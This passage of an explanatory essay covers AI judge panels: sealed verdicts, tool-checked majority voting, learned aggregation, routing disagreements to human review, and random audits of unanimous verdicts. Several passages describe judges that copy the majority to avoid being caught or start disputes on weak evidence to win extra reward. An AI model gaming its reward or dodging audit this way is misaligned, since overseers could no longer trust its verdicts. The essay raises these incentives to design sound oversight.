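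Contests with a single winner have a similar effect on numerical forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), each forecaster has a shared signal and a private one, and the closest forecast wins a prize. Forecasters exaggerate their private information to stand out, which makes the average forecast more accurate than if everyone reported honestly, but anyone who relies on a single forecast gets an exaggerated one. The exaggeration counteracts the underuse of private evidence in Morris and Shin's model. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) add that when outcomes are noisy, weaker competitors often win such contests by chance.

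### Sealed verdicts

All these rewards need true answers for at least some items. A developer can prevent the cascade without true answers or special rewards by recording every judge's verdict before showing any of them to the other judges. Mann doubts that hiding earlier choices is practical on public review sites, but the developer of an AI panel controls what each judge reads.

Judges who work separately can still be exposed to earlier verdicts. Mann points out that scientific reviewers who work separately may know an author's reputation, which partly reflects what past reviewers decided. Similarly, code might come with an "approved" label or a comment from an earlier reviewer, which the developer would have to remove for the verdicts to be blind.

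If the judges discuss the item afterwards, the developer should keep both the sealed and the revised verdicts. Comparing the two on audit items would show whether discussion corrects more mistakes than it causes. In the debates that Wynn and colleagues studied, it often failed to do so. Sealing verdicts doesn't remove mistakes the judges share, or the incentive to guess the majority verdict where training has rewarded agreement.

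### Checking answers with tools

A tool can give a panel evidence that its members' opinions don't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a tool-based check to majority-vote training. A separate model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. Training then rewards the answer with the most votes.

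The table compares accuracy for two small Qwen models on mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME competition and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The tool was Python for the mathematics problems and a logic solver for the puzzles.

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 52.1% |
| Majority vote | 15.8% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote with tool check | 20.8% | 78.5% |

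Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the tool check beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. A second model checking the solutions without running any code accounted for about half of the five-point gain in the table.

The mathematics gains alone don't show that outside evidence is necessary. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weighted votes by the model's own confidence and gave different groups of samples separate pseudo-labels. This method used no outside evidence, yet it beat ordinary majority-vote training in 15 of 16 comparisons, with average gains of 1.8 to 4.4 points depending on the model. The logic puzzle results are more persuasive support for outside evidence, because majority voting made the model worse on those puzzles and the solver reversed the loss. A model's confidence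 also can't reveal mistakes it makes confidently.

The model that wrote the Python programs classified solutions correctly only 73% of the time, and the reported figures imply that it approved about half of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones. In the earlier example, 18 of 32 samples shared a wrong answer and 10 were right. If each approved solution got five votes instead of one, the wrong answer would get about 33 votes on average and the right one 31, so the wrong answer would still usually win, though it would usually lose if 12 samples were right. Discarding every unapproved solution worked less well than giving approved ones more votes, and a very weak checking model could make training less stable than it would be with a plain majority vote.

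A reliable test can replace the answer key. In code review, running a program on a suspicious input can prove that one judge was right to flag the program, even if eight others passed it. A run without errors is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, since the program may still fail on other inputs.

### Learning when to trust the majority

A developer with labelled questions can also learn how far to trust different patterns of agreement. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) gave 4,000 questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used 3,200 of the questions to train and tune a separate program that picks the best answer. The program used how similar the answers were, how sound the reasoning looked and which model wrote each answer. On the remaining 800 questions, its accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher than that of the majority answer and 4.6 points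 higher than that of the best single model.

Similarity between answers was the most useful information, so agreement was valuable once the program had learned from true answers when to rely on it. Simply taking the majority answer scored 3.5 points lower than the best model. The program can't correct a mistake that all three models make.

### Sending disagreements to review

Developers can also use disagreement between judges to choose which items a person should review. Suppose three independent judges from the rare-flaw example assess 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed. A majority vote catches 65 of the flawed items. If a person reviews the roughly 200 items on which the judges disagree and is always right, the number caught rises to 94.

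Reviews of disagreements alone are a poor basis for rewarding judges. A judge can avoid being caught in a mistake by matching the others, and if winning a disputed case earns an extra reward, a judge may start disputes on weak evidence. Audits used to set rewards should therefore include a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

The same sample is the only protection against shared blind spots. If all three judges miss the same 40 flaws, those flaws cause no disagreement and remain among the about 810 items that every judge passes. Checking 60 of these items at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. The number of checks needed depends on how common the problem is and how much confidence the auditor wants, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out for audits of AI service providers. Sixty checks would therefore also be enough for a panel that had passed eight million items with the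 same share of hidden flaws.

The checks can also show that judges make few errors. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports a manual check of 272 verdicts, a random 20% of those AI judges gave on brain-imaging tasks. The check confirmed 261. The other 11 were off by one step of severity, and none confused a supported claim with an unsupported one.
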